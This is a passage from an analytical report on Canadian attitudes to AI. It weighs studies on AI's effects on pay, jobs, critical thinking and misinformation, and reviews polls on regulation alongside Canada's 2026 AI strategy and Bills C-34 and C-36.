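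In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) tested whether using AI raises pay. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. They linked each worker's answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation.

AI users whose employers encouraged its use earned about 9% more than similar people in the same occupation who did not use AI and whose employers did not encourage it. Other AI users earned about 4% more. But the users already earned more in records from before ChatGPT, so these gaps alone are not evidence that AI raised their pay.

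To separate the two explanations, Humlum and Vestergaard used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's pay changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If users earned 109 kroner for every 100 that non-users earned, both before and after the release, then AI had added nothing. The average effect on earnings was about zero, and they could rule out an effect of more than 2% in either direction. Neither daily users nor people who said AI saved them over an hour a day saw a gain.

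The strongest evidence against the argument that unequal use of AI widens income gaps is that better-paid people were more likely to take up AI, but using it had not raised their pay. A survey taken at a single moment, such as the institute's polls, can't show whether higher pay led to AI use or AI use led to higher pay.

The study has limits that matter for inequality. Two years is a short time for pay to adjust, and the study's records end before AI could work through long tasks by itself. The comparison would also miss an effect that raised or lowered everyone's pay equally, although Humlum and Vestergaard give several reasons to think any such effect was small. All 11 occupations involve mainly office or professional work, so the results don't show how AI affects the pay gap between, for example, accountants and cleaners.

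Since ChatGPT's release, AI users in Denmark have been somewhat more likely than non-users to change occupation, especially to become IT support specialists or office clerks, jobs that don't require formal credentials. Between November 2022 and December 2024, the earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. AI could reduce inequality if it helps people without credentials into better-paid work, but this comparison doesn't show how much AI contributed, because people often change occupation for higher pay and the comparison group includes workers who didn't switch.

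TD Economics, the research arm of a Canadian bank, sees early signs that AI is raising pay for high-skilled workers in the United States. That would widen wage gaps, but high-skilled workers' pay can rise for many other reasons. Danish ChatGPT users, for example, already earned more than non-users before it was released.

### Jobs in Canada

AI could also increase inequality by taking some people's jobs. Statistics Canada's Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, looked for job losses in the national Labour Force Survey. They grouped occupations by how much of the work AI could do and by whether it was more likely to assist workers or replace them. Between November 2022 and December 2025, employment in the jobs that AI seemed most likely to replace grew by about 10% for men and 5% for women, which was not significantly different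 from the growth in other jobs.

Employment became more unequal in other ways. It grew by 10% to 20% among employees with a university degree and hardly grew among those with a high school diploma or less. Among people aged 15 to 29, employment rose by about 5%, while their population grew by 9%. Among people aged 30 to 49, employment rose by 10% and population by 11%. These differences appeared both in jobs that AI can do and in jobs where it can do little of the work, which suggests that AI was not the main cause.

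A less reassuring analysis by the Bank of Canada used the same survey to follow unemployed people. It estimated that in 2015–19, those from occupations more exposed to AI were 2.2 percentage points less likely to find a job than those from unexposed occupations. By 2025, the gap had grown to 13.9 points. Workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to lose or leave them.

The 13.9-point gap overstates what a typical worker faces, because it compares an occupation AI could affect completely with one it could not affect at all, and no real job is at either extreme. For two occupations 30 percentage points apart in exposure, the gap would be about 4 points in 2025, up from less than 1. A 4-point gap is still a real disadvantage for someone who needs work. But the increase may not be due to AI. The earlier period ended three years before ChatGPT's release, and the pandemic, a surge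 in immigration and trade disputes all came in between.

The two Canadian results can both be true. If companies keep their staff but hire fewer people, the unemployed notice first, and total employment can take years to show the change. Slower hiring would hurt young people most, because more of them are looking for a first job. The 2025 version of a US study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, estimated that employment of early-career workers in exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to others. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but companies that had adopted AI did not account for it, which makes AI a less likely cause there.

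Canadian evidence on young workers is also mixed. *AI on the Horizon*, from the research group Signal49, reports that employers were more likely to cut junior roles because of AI. A newer Statistics Canada study emphasized the opposite, judging by the title of MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The employers' reports can be accurate even if the junior jobs they cut because of AI explain little of a national decline.

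### Which jobs are at risk

Researchers also disagree about whether AI mainly threatens well-paid or badly paid jobs. The answer largely determines how job losses would affect wage inequality. Mehdi and Frenette found that jobs exposed to AI were more likely to be well paid, permanent and full-time, with a pension. Losing such jobs would hurt the people who hold them, but it could narrow the pay gap between high earners and everyone else.

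The Bank of Canada used a different index, which accounts for ethical and legal limits on what AI may do. On that index, judges and dentists are among the least exposed workers, and the most exposed include data entry clerks, receptionists, payroll administrators and customer service representatives. Most of those are modestly paid office jobs. If those jobs disappeared while judges and dentists kept theirs, wage inequality would grow.

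In the International Monetary Fund working paper *AI Adoption and Inequality* (2025), Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli argue that hopeful and gloomy forecasts differ because they describe different ways AI affects the economy. In the hopeful forecasts, AI mainly disrupts high-income jobs. Even then, a lawyer who loses work to AI is more likely than a receptionist to own shares that rise in value when companies save on wages.

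### Workers and owners

In the United States, employee pay and benefits make up roughly half of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. Much of the rest is profit, rent and interest, which go to owners.

Workers' share of total income has been declining since about 1970, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI caused it. The share can also fall while workers' pay rises. If total income rises from 100 to 103 and pay rises from 50 to 51, the workers' share falls from 50% to 49.5%.

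The AI boom could lower workers' share of total income even if AI replaced no workers. Total income includes profits at companies that sell AI chips. It also includes depreciation, the value that equipment loses each year, which is high for data centres because chips soon become outdated. To isolate the effect of adopting AI, economists would have to compare pay and profits at companies that adopted it with those at similar companies that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard compared pay and found no change in total wages at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, but they could not tell whether profits had risen because their data on companies' finances ended in 2022.

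AI may also have produced few gains to share so far. *AI Paradox*, a Bank of Canada staff paper (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026), notes that productivity growth in advanced economies is still subdued despite rapid improvements in AI.

If AI does produce large gains, their distribution will depend heavily on who owns the companies. According to a July 2026 speech published by the BIS, an international organisation of central banks, the top tenth of American households hold 59% of wealth and the bottom half hold less than 3%. Gains from AI would probably be split more unequally than that, because shares in companies are usually more concentrated than wealth as a whole.

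Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, combine this with the experiments on weaker workers. In their model, AI makes people more equal at any given task but shifts economic value towards assets that a few people or companies own. The 7% who expect AI to promote equality and the 56% who expect the opposite could then both be right, about different kinds of inequality. The model is theoretical, but it shows why results from a call centre cannot settle whether AI increases inequality.

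Many of the largest AI companies are American, so some of the income that shifts from Canadian workers to owners would leave the country. Canadians would get part of it back through pension funds that invest abroad, though people without a workplace pension would get less.

### Two Canadian views

*Is AI going to lead to mass unemployment and increasing inequality?* (Wyonch, 2026), a memo for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Toronto think tank, argues that such fears are overblown. About 19% of Canadian businesses use AI, and 89.4% of those that adopted it in 2025 reported no related change in employment. Black and Indigenous Canadians, younger workers and people with less education are more likely than others to hold jobs that machines could do, but they held those jobs before AI became a commercial product. Wyonch argues that AI does not create this inequality, and recommends education, training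 and faster adoption of AI.

The employment figures are useful, but they count companies, so a bank that cut 1,000 positions counts the same as a bakery that cut none. A company that hired fewer graduates might also report no change. Wyonch does acknowledge that the effects are appearing as jobs that are never created and wage growth that never happens, which fits the Bank of Canada's results.

The gaps between groups existed before AI, but AI could still widen them. This would happen if disadvantaged groups hold more of the jobs that AI replaces, even if AI treats everyone in those jobs alike. Most July respondents were probably concerned with whether society becomes more unequal, not whether AI is the original cause.

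One of Wyonch's examples also points towards less inequality. In the United Kingdom, the extra pay that workers earned for tasks exposed to AI fell by 12% between 2017 and 2024. Wyonch presents this as a cost of the transition, and for those workers it is, but it also brings their pay closer to other people's. Much of that period, however, came before ChatGPT was released.

Mertins-Kirkwood and Pettigrew (2026) take almost the opposite view in *Think twice*, a guide from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning research institute. They argue that the AI industry's harms outweigh the "speculative benefits" of adopting AI, that AI's spread is not inevitable, and that Canadians should be prepared to push back. Their case covers the whole industry, including its effects on energy use, public services and human rights, so evidence that employment has held up would answer only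 part of it.

The Danish results partly support both views. Like Wyonch, Humlum and Vestergaard found no sign that companies adopting AI were reducing their workforces. But two years of widespread use had not raised users' average pay either, so the gains that would justify faster adoption were still speculative, at least for workers. Wyonch expects those gains to come because earlier technologies eventually raised living standards. That is a reasonable expectation for average living standards, but the average can rise while the gap between rich and poor grows.

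## Worries about weaker thinking and about telling real content from AI-generated content

According to VOCM, 41% of the July respondents worried that relying on AI would affect critical thinking and problem-solving, and 36% said it was getting harder to tell real content from AI-generated content. Both figures are lower than the share who expected AI to create inequality, which was more than half. VOCM did not report whether people picked the two worries from a list, which would make both figures low, or judged each one separately.

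Leger got a similar result in August 2025, when almost half of its respondents worried that AI would contribute to cognitive decline, The Canadian Press reported. That share was slightly higher than Angus Reid's, although one might expect fewer people to worry about cognitive decline because it sounds more serious than an effect on critical thinking. The difference probably reflects how each pollster asked the question, and is not good evidence that the worry faded over the following 11 months.

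A much larger share, 88%, told the company Angus Reid in February 2026 that AI would make people too dependent on technology. But dependence is broader than weaker thinking. A driver can depend on her phone's map without reasoning any worse at work. People may also notice dependence more easily in others than in themselves. In Jedwab and Cukier's April 2026 survey, only about a third felt increasingly dependent on AI tools, although more than half of those aged 18 to 24 did.

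The same distinction helps explain why 36% is so far below the 95% who were worried about misinformation in October 2025. The October statement was that AI-generated misinformation would become "one of the biggest challenges facing society in the next few years". Someone who is sure she can spot a fake video could agree with that because she expects other people to be fooled. She might well have rejected the July item, which, as VOCM worded it, is about what is already happening.

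### Three claims about thinking

Suppose a student asks a chatbot to summarise every chapter of her history textbook. She probably puts in less effort while using it, she may then do worse in an exam without it, and after several years she may be unable to work through a difficult text on her own. These are three separate claims, and evidence for one does not establish the next. For example, an accountant who uses a calculator puts less effort into long division, but she may divide just as well without it the next day.

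The last claim also covers two harms, losing a skill and never learning it. Most of the experiments on AI involve students or people practising a task, so they are better evidence about learning than about the decline of adults' existing skills. VOCM's wording doesn't specify whose thinking respondents were worried about, so a parent, for example, may have been thinking of her children's homework.

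Few of the experiments test critical thinking itself, which *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as purposeful judgment involving interpretation, analysis, evaluation and inference. Fraction problems and factual quizzes are easier to mark but measure only part of this.

### Effort while using AI

Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for handing mental work to a tool. In the best-known experiment on offloading to AI, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, participants who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity across brain networks involved in memory, attention and planning. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what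 they had written. Kosmyna and colleagues called this reduced engagement "cognitive debt".

Connectivity here means how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. Weaker connectivity is expected when people leave some of the writing to ChatGPT, and it does not show that their brains were harmed. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence of reduced effort.

ChatGPT users also remained less engaged when they later wrote without it, which would be more worrying if it held up. But *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that only 18 participants were left in that last session, too few to settle the matter. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue in a comment on the MIT paper that its results should be interpreted more conservatively.

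A much larger dataset also suggests reduced effort. *PAUSE* describes a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with adaptive tutors, programs that choose exercises to suit each student. After ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on problems that AI could easily solve fell sharply.

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) found that neither academic seniority nor experience with generative AI automatically made students more responsible users. However, much of the research on AI and critical thinking relies on people's descriptions of their own behaviour at a single point in time, and people may not notice how hard they are thinking.

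Offloading also depends on circumstances. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, studied 334 university students preparing for an exam with a reward for good performance. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor after doing some reading, and some could use it freely. Access to the tutor raised test results and, as the title indicates, did not displace reading. These students had a reason to learn the material, which people in online experiments often lack.

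Software can also discourage offloading. In August 2026, the paper *Designing Against Deskilling* found that people practising fractions with an AI assistant offloaded less when feedback prompted them to reflect on their own thinking.

### Performance without AI afterwards

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of harm. In the first experiment, the researchers recruited 354 Americans online and gave them 12 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group could ask GPT-5, which already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to do alone. People who had used AI solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

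That 17-point gap is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but those with AI could pass without knowing anything about fractions. Judging by the sample sizes, they excluded 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group.

The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone before the AI became available. The AI group then solved 71% of the final problems and the others 77%, a smaller gap than in the first experiment. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, also found that people did worse after losing access to AI.

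How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Those who had the assistant but reported not using it solved 89%. The AI group excluding those who mainly asked for answers averaged about 80%, so the people who asked for answers account for the whole gap.

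This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because participants chose how to use the assistant. All the groups did about equally well on the first three problems, but those were easy. People who wanted to finish quickly may have both asked for answers and later skipped problems. Liu and colleagues paid everyone the same regardless of how many problems they solved.

Liu and colleagues cite an earlier school trial that directly varied the kind of help students received. In that trial, Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version that guided students instead of just giving them answers partly avoided this harm.

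Several other trials found that AI improved later results. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an analytical essay, with or without ordinary generative AI. The students worked under supervision and then took tests without AI. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students over three semesters. They helped instructors build AI tools for their own courses and randomly assigned classes to get the tools immediately or a term later. They measured learning mainly with supervised paper exams.

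The table gives the effects in standard deviations. The gains are similar in size to the average gain in the Sierra Leone trial.

| Trial | Help from AI | Effect on later test |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | GPT-5, supplied with the solutions | −0.45 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | The same, with a fairer comparison | −0.20 |
| Fischer and colleagues | An AI tutor alongside a textbook | +0.23 |
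| Contractor and Reyes | Ordinary generative AI while learning a new topic | +0.27 |
| Li and colleagues | Tools that instructors designed for their courses | +0.26 to +0.32 |

Li and colleagues say their positive result contradicts those of the other major studies. They attribute the difference to the role of instructors, who know their students. Most of the instructors required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before getting an answer. Two of the researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, had also worked on the school trial that found harm, so the conflicting results come partly from the same people.

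But no class in the trial received a standard chatbot for comparison, so Li and colleagues could not test their explanation. Contractor and Reyes's result also counts against that explanation, because their students learned more with AI that no instructor had adapted.

A better explanation may be that AI replaced different kinds of work in these experiments. In the fraction experiments, people without AI spent the session practising exactly what the test would cover, and those who asked AI for answers missed that practice. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, people without AI had to learn about an unfamiliar subject unaided, and a chatbot's explanations may have prevented confusion without replacing much useful work. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, also distinguishes AI use that preserves the mental work needed for learning from AI use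 that displaces it.

Good tutoring can preserve that work. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to AI tutors, human tutors or no tutor as they prepared for questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, and found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, report more modest results for mathematics practice. The most encouraging results on a delayed test came when students had AI help within a program that required them to master each skill, but those results were only marginally significant.

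Li and colleagues' estimate is less certain than you would expect from the number of students, because they assigned whole classes and the learning analysis covered only 44 classes during the experiment, plus earlier terms for comparison. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller estimate ran from 0.02 to 0.51. The courses were mostly in applied science and mathematics, and instructors willing to design an AI tool are probably more enthusiastic than most. Students in the comparison classes could presumably still use ChatGPT on their own, so the trial tested the effect of adding teacher-designed tools, not of using AI in general.

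Grades for work done at home can't replace such tests. In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026), Hausman and colleagues studied about 36,000 students in Israel. They found that the availability of AI raised average grades by roughly 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses graded mostly on take-home exams and assignments. The higher grades could mean that students learned more or that ChatGPT did some of their assignments.

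### Whether the effects last

Liu and colleagues tested people minutes after taking the assistant away, so their results can't show whether anyone would still have done worse the next morning or after a few hours of ordinary practice. Contractor and Reyes tested their students again after a week, and the gains from AI were still there.

The best evidence of lasting harm is the analysis of 3.2 million tutor interactions. Students spent less time on problems that AI could solve and did worse on later supervised questions that tested what they had retained. The analysis covers a much longer period than any of the experiments. But students after ChatGPT's release may have differed from earlier ones in other ways, such as how much school they missed during the pandemic. The finding is also about retention, and a student who forgets some algebra can still be capable of learning it.

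Liu and colleagues cite one experiment that found a longer-lasting effect, in which undergraduates performed worse after coursework with AI (Barcaui, 2025). They say most earlier evidence that AI erodes existing skills is correlational. Such a correlation could arise because people who find a task hard are more likely to ask AI to do it.

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* raises the possibility of a lasting decline. Students who repeatedly delegate their thinking to AI could become less able to do it themselves, so they would need AI more and practise even less. This cycle is plausible, but it would stop if students still had to work alone regularly, as they do when they study for supervised exams.

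To test whether AI use erodes adults' critical thinking, researchers would need to recruit people who already reason well, randomly assign some of them to use AI heavily for a year or more, then test everyone without AI, both immediately and after a break. None of these experiments comes close to that design. They also mostly involve AI that answers questions, while current AI agents can carry out whole projects, which leaves their users with fewer chances to practise.

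The 41% therefore have good reason to worry about students who use AI to get answers instead of practising. But several careful trials found that AI use improved learning, so the evidence does not support a general claim that using AI makes people worse at thinking. It is still unknown whether heavy use slowly weakens adults' judgment.

### What Canadians report about misinformation

Statistics Canada has asked a question similar to the one that produced the 36% figure. *Shifting perceptions of misinformation in Canada* (Foran and Bilodeau, 2026) uses a spring 2025 survey to study how people aged 15 and over experience false news and information online. 47% said they found it harder to tell true from false than three years earlier, 42% said it was about the same, and 11% said it was easier.

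Statistics Canada's result is stronger evidence about the country as a whole than a poll of the Angus Reid Forum, because the agency drew a random sample of about 30,000 dwellings. About 40% responded, far more than in a typical telephone poll. The 95% confidence interval for the 47% is 46% to 48%.

Content can be accurate or false whether a person or an AI made it. A real photograph of a 2015 flood is misinformation if someone posts it as yesterday's flood, while an AI-written summary of the weather forecast may be accurate. Some of the 47% may have been struggling with misleading headlines that people wrote. The figure shows that uncertainty about what to believe online is widespread, but doesn't measure how much AI contributes to it.

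The trend is uncertain too. In October 2023, 44% reported growing difficulty, but that survey used a different method, and Foran and Bilodeau warn against comparing the two surveys directly. The share who were very or extremely concerned about misinformation barely changed, from 59% in 2023 to 61% in 2025. AI-generated images and video improved a great deal in those years, so one might have expected a larger rise if they were the main source of concern.

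Four in five Canadians (80%) saw information online at least once a month that they suspected was misleading, false or inaccurate. This figure leaves out false stories that people believed and includes true ones that they wrongly doubted, so it doesn't measure how much false information they saw. Foran and Bilodeau similarly note that groups that reported seeing less misinformation, such as people without a high school diploma, may have encountered less of it or noticed less of it.

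### Ability, confidence and distrust

People can report difficulty telling true from false without being bad at it. Among Canadians with a bachelor's degree, 52% said it had become harder, compared with 40% of those who had not finished high school. Graduates are unlikely to be worse at it, and Foran and Bilodeau suggest that graduates may be more aware of how hard it is to evaluate information online. They also cite research in which women were more likely than men to believe misinformation but had a more accurate sense of their own ability to detect it.

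If the July result follows the same pattern, the 36% will include some of the most capable people and exclude some of the easiest to fool. An advertising campaign that taught people how convincing AI-generated video has become could raise that share without making anyone worse at spotting it.

Measuring people's ability to spot AI-generated content requires a test. Researchers typically show people a mix of real and AI-generated items and ask which is which. If half the items are real, guessing gives 50% accuracy on average. Overall accuracy can be misleading, though, as a hypothetical test with 50 real and 50 AI-generated videos shows.

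| Viewer | AI videos identified | Real videos identified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% |
| Doubts everything | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% |
| Doubts most things | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 55% |
| Can tell the difference | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80% |

A viewer who assumes every video is fake would get a perfect score on a test that used only AI-generated videos, even though she can't detect AI any better than someone who believes everything. Researchers therefore need to report results for real and AI-generated items separately. They can also measure confidence by asking people how many items they think they got right. Someone who scores 55% but thinks she scored 90% is in more danger of being fooled than someone who knows she is nearly guessing.

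Even a capable viewer would wrongly suspect many real videos if fakes were rare. If five of 100 videos are AI-generated, a viewer with 80% accuracy correctly identifies four of them but also suspects 19 of the 95 real ones, so only four of her 23 suspicions are right. As AI-generated videos become more common, a larger share of her suspicions are right, but she also misses more fakes.

General distrust of true content is itself harmful, and Canadian polls suggest that it is already common. In early 2025, 59% of Canadians told Social Media Lab that they no longer trusted the political news they saw online because it might be fake or manipulated. Fewer, 47%, told Statistics Canada that spring that telling true from false had become harder. The questions and samples differed, but the results fit the idea that some people have stopped trusting political news without finding it harder to judge.

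Distrust can affect private messages too. *PAUSE* describes a 2023 experiment in which AI made email replies more polished and positive, but recipients trusted the sender less if they suspected AI had helped. Because such suspicions can be wrong, a person who writes a careful condolence letter herself may get less credit for it when the reader knows a chatbot could have produced it in seconds.

Doubt can be useful. CIRA (2026) reported in July that Canadians were questioning AI-generated content as they decided what information to trust. Someone who checks a surprising video against a news site can reject a fake and still accept a real one, which someone who has given up on online news can't do.

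The surveys partly support the 36%, since many Canadians do find it harder to know what to believe. People may well have become worse at recognising AI-generated content, because it keeps getting more realistic, but the surveys can't establish this. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the same kind of test over several years, with new examples from the latest AI each time.

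## What Canadians want governments to do about AI

A person may expect AI to do harm without wanting governments to regulate it, or want regulation without expecting it to work. A pharmacist may find AI as useful as medicine and still want it regulated, as medicine is. A translator who is sure AI will take her job may think no law could stop it.

In the Angus Reid Institute's May 2026 poll, most respondents expected AI to eliminate at least some jobs and rejected the statement that it is a force for good. Most also wanted governments to regulate it heavily, but very few thought governments could keep up with it.

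### What respondents wanted in May 2026

On four subjects, the Angus Reid Institute asked which of two opposing statements came closer to respondents' own views.

| Subject | More common view | Less common view | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Canadian governments must regulate AI heavily, even if that slows development: 68% | Leave it to technology companies to regulate themselves: 16% | 16% |
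| Governments' ability | No government can regulate AI quickly enough to keep pace: 74% | Governments can regulate it effectively as it develops: 14% | 12% |
| Federal government's own use of AI | Be cautious, because of risks and unintended consequences: 70% | Invest in AI and adopt it to streamline services: 20% | 10% |
| AI infrastructure | Canada needs its own, to keep digital services under Canadian control: 46% | Not really a concern in a global technology economy: 25% | 28% |

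The question about regulation had no middle option, so someone who wanted a few modest rules had to pick heavy regulation, self-regulation or "not sure". Some of the 68% who chose heavy regulation probably want less than that. But the statement they chose also included a drawback of regulation, so it tests support better than asking whether regulation is a good idea.

Leger found even more support for regulation in August 2025. Global News' *Canadian governments should regulate AI, 85% of Canadians say* reports that people said governments need to regulate AI for safety. That wording mentions a benefit of regulation but no drawback. The Angus Reid Institute asked about heavy regulation and mentioned that it might slow development, so its lower figure doesn't show that support fell between the two polls.

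Mentioning a drawback may have deterred fewer people than the 17-point difference suggests, because 81% of the institute's respondents who chose a side chose heavy regulation. Social Media Lab found similar support in early 2025, when nearly eight in ten Canadians wanted governments to regulate current generative AI tools and prepare rules for future ones.

### Differences between parties

Support for regulation varied a good deal with how people voted in the 2025 federal election. The table combines the institute's figures with the taxation figures from *Canadians Want AI Regulated — And Taxed* (Fric and Fournier, 2026). The last column is the share who agreed that governments should tax companies more heavily if they replace employees with AI.

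| Vote in 2025 | Regulate heavily | Leave it to companies | Tax companies that replace workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 52% | 30% | 72% |
| Liberal | 84% | 5% | 86% |
| New Democratic Party | 86% | 5% | 87% |
| Bloc Québécois | 71% | 11% | 72% |
| All respondents | 68% | 16% | 79% |

Conservative voters were much less keen on regulation than Liberal voters, but they still preferred it to self-regulation. The poll included only about 100 New Democrat voters and about 100 Bloc voters, so the figures for those two groups are rough.

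Among Conservatives, 72% supported the tax and 52% supported regulation, but the format of the questions could explain nearly all of that difference. The institute asked people to agree or disagree with the tax and didn't let them say they were unsure, while 18% of Conservatives were unsure about regulation. If all of those unsure Conservatives had chosen regulation, its support would have reached 70%. The institute also didn't mention any drawback of the tax, such as higher prices or companies moving work abroad.

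The tax would also be hard to design. Suppose one insurance company dismisses 50 claims clerks after buying AI software, and another buys the same software and doesn't replace 50 clerks when they retire. The tax office could see the dismissals, but it would struggle to show that the second company stopped hiring because of AI. A tax on layoffs alone would miss the slower hiring that may already be hurting young workers.

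Among people with household incomes above $200,000, 33% favoured the federal government actively investing in its own use of AI, compared with 17% of those with incomes below $100,000. Federal employees already have an internal chatbot called CANChat and an AI translation tool, so the government is deciding how quickly to expand its use of AI.

### Wanting regulation while doubting governments

At least 42% of respondents wanted heavy regulation and also thought no government could keep pace with AI. These views are consistent unless those respondents thought regulation would do no good at all.

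Regulation can help without keeping up with the technology. Police catch only a small share of speeding drivers, but most people still want speed limits. A law that makes a company liable when its chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself would also apply to next year's chatbots, even if legislators know nothing about how they work.

The two beliefs can support each other, because a person who thinks governments are too slow has a good reason to accept slower development that gives governments time to catch up. The institute asked about "governments around the world", so the 74% does not measure opinion of Canada's government in particular.

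The 68% suggests that voters would tolerate rules that impose some cost on the industry. The 74% is a reason to write rules that stay useful as AI changes, rather than a list of banned features that would soon be out of date. Such rules could establish liability for harm, broad duties for companies, and a regulator with enough expertise and authority to update detailed requirements without a new act of Parliament.

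Few respondents took doubt about governments as a reason to prefer self-regulation. At least 58% doubted that governments could keep pace but did not choose to leave the matter to companies.

### The federal AI strategy

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national AI strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026, two days after the institute published its poll. The strategy is based on the premise that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they use it, and will use it only if they trust it. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes low trust and low AI literacy as "the binding constraints" on deeper use.

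| Area | Main promises |
|---|---|
| Protection | New privacy and online safety laws; $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, partly to evaluate AI models; a certificate for trustworthy AI products; work on watermarks for AI-generated content |
| Adoption | Raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034; free basic AI training for everyone; AI agents for all post-secondary students |
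| Jobs | Help create up to 250,000 jobs through AI adoption by 2031; create up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements for young people; expand training by employers |

The strategy's protections fit the public's wish for regulation, but 70% of respondents also wanted the federal government to be cautious about adopting AI. The government instead plans to speed up its purchases of AI and be an early customer for Canadian products. It has promised to keep people in charge of important decisions, though, which may reassure some of the 70%.

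The plans for jobs don't address the main worry about employment either. The 250,000 figure counts jobs created without subtracting jobs lost, and the institute noted that a leaked draft of the strategy contained no estimate of the net effect. Half of the 90,000 places for young people would be student placements and summer jobs, many of which are presumably temporary.

The government also wants to use tax breaks for research and investment to make AI cheaper for companies to adopt. Its actions for workers are mainly training, placements and tracking AI's effects on the labour market, and they include no extra tax on companies that replace staff with AI.

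The claim that distrust is holding back adoption is only partly convincing. According to the strategy itself, 78% of companies that have not adopted AI don't see how it would benefit the goods or services they provide, and more trust would not change that. Distrust probably matters more for individuals, since some Canadians give it as their reason for avoiding generative AI.

Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* puts the strategy's spending at more than $2 billion, including measures the government had already announced. The Canadian Press' *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026) calls the strategy "light on timelines and details".

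### The bills that followed

The government's 2022 bill, C-27, would have combined new privacy law with a comprehensive framework for regulating AI, but it failed. This time the government chose narrower laws, as the law firm DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026) explains. The government introduced two bills in June 2026, within two weeks of the strategy.

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, covers large social media services and AI chatbots. It would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", reduce the risk of harmful content and have procedures for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the law. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault gives the maximum penalty as $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, with higher fines for offences.

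Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but said its effect depends on the details. Many of those details would come later, in regulations.

This makes the law easier to update as AI changes, but slow to start. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), law professor Michael Geist reports that one member of Parliament defended the approach by saying a bill covering everything would run to 1,500 pages. An opposition member said the government estimated that the commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to be ready.

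The delay matters most for the bill's best-known measure, a ban on social media accounts for people under 16. Services could earn an exemption by protecting children well enough, but the ban may start before there is a commission to approve exemptions. Many adults might then have to prove their age to services that later receive exemptions.

By 5 December, a parliamentary committee had nearly finished hearing witnesses on C-34 and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, said he was open to changes. The Liberals have a majority, so they can decide which amendments pass.

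Bill C-36 would replace Canada's 25-year-old privacy law for businesses. It deals mainly with personal data, though the law firm Miller Thomson expects the bill's rules on automated decisions to affect companies that use AI. Fines could reach $25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reports Geist's estimate that the law will not take effect until about 2030. Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026) shows that the House of Commons had not begun second-reading debate by late July.

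Critics also object to the plan to move enforcement of the privacy law from the independent Privacy Commissioner to the new Digital Safety Commission. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36*, a campaign page, argues that the commission would answer to the AI minister, Evan Solomon, who is also responsible for attracting AI investors to Canada. This is a reasonable concern, because people who already doubt governments are unlikely to trust a regulator they see as too close to the industry. Solomon promised in September that the regulator would have "teeth", as reported by Nichols (2026) in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*, but the power to impose large fines would not make it independent.

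Neither bill regulates AI in general or addresses job losses. They could set strict rules for chatbots and personal data and still do much less than the 68% wanted.

### Data centres

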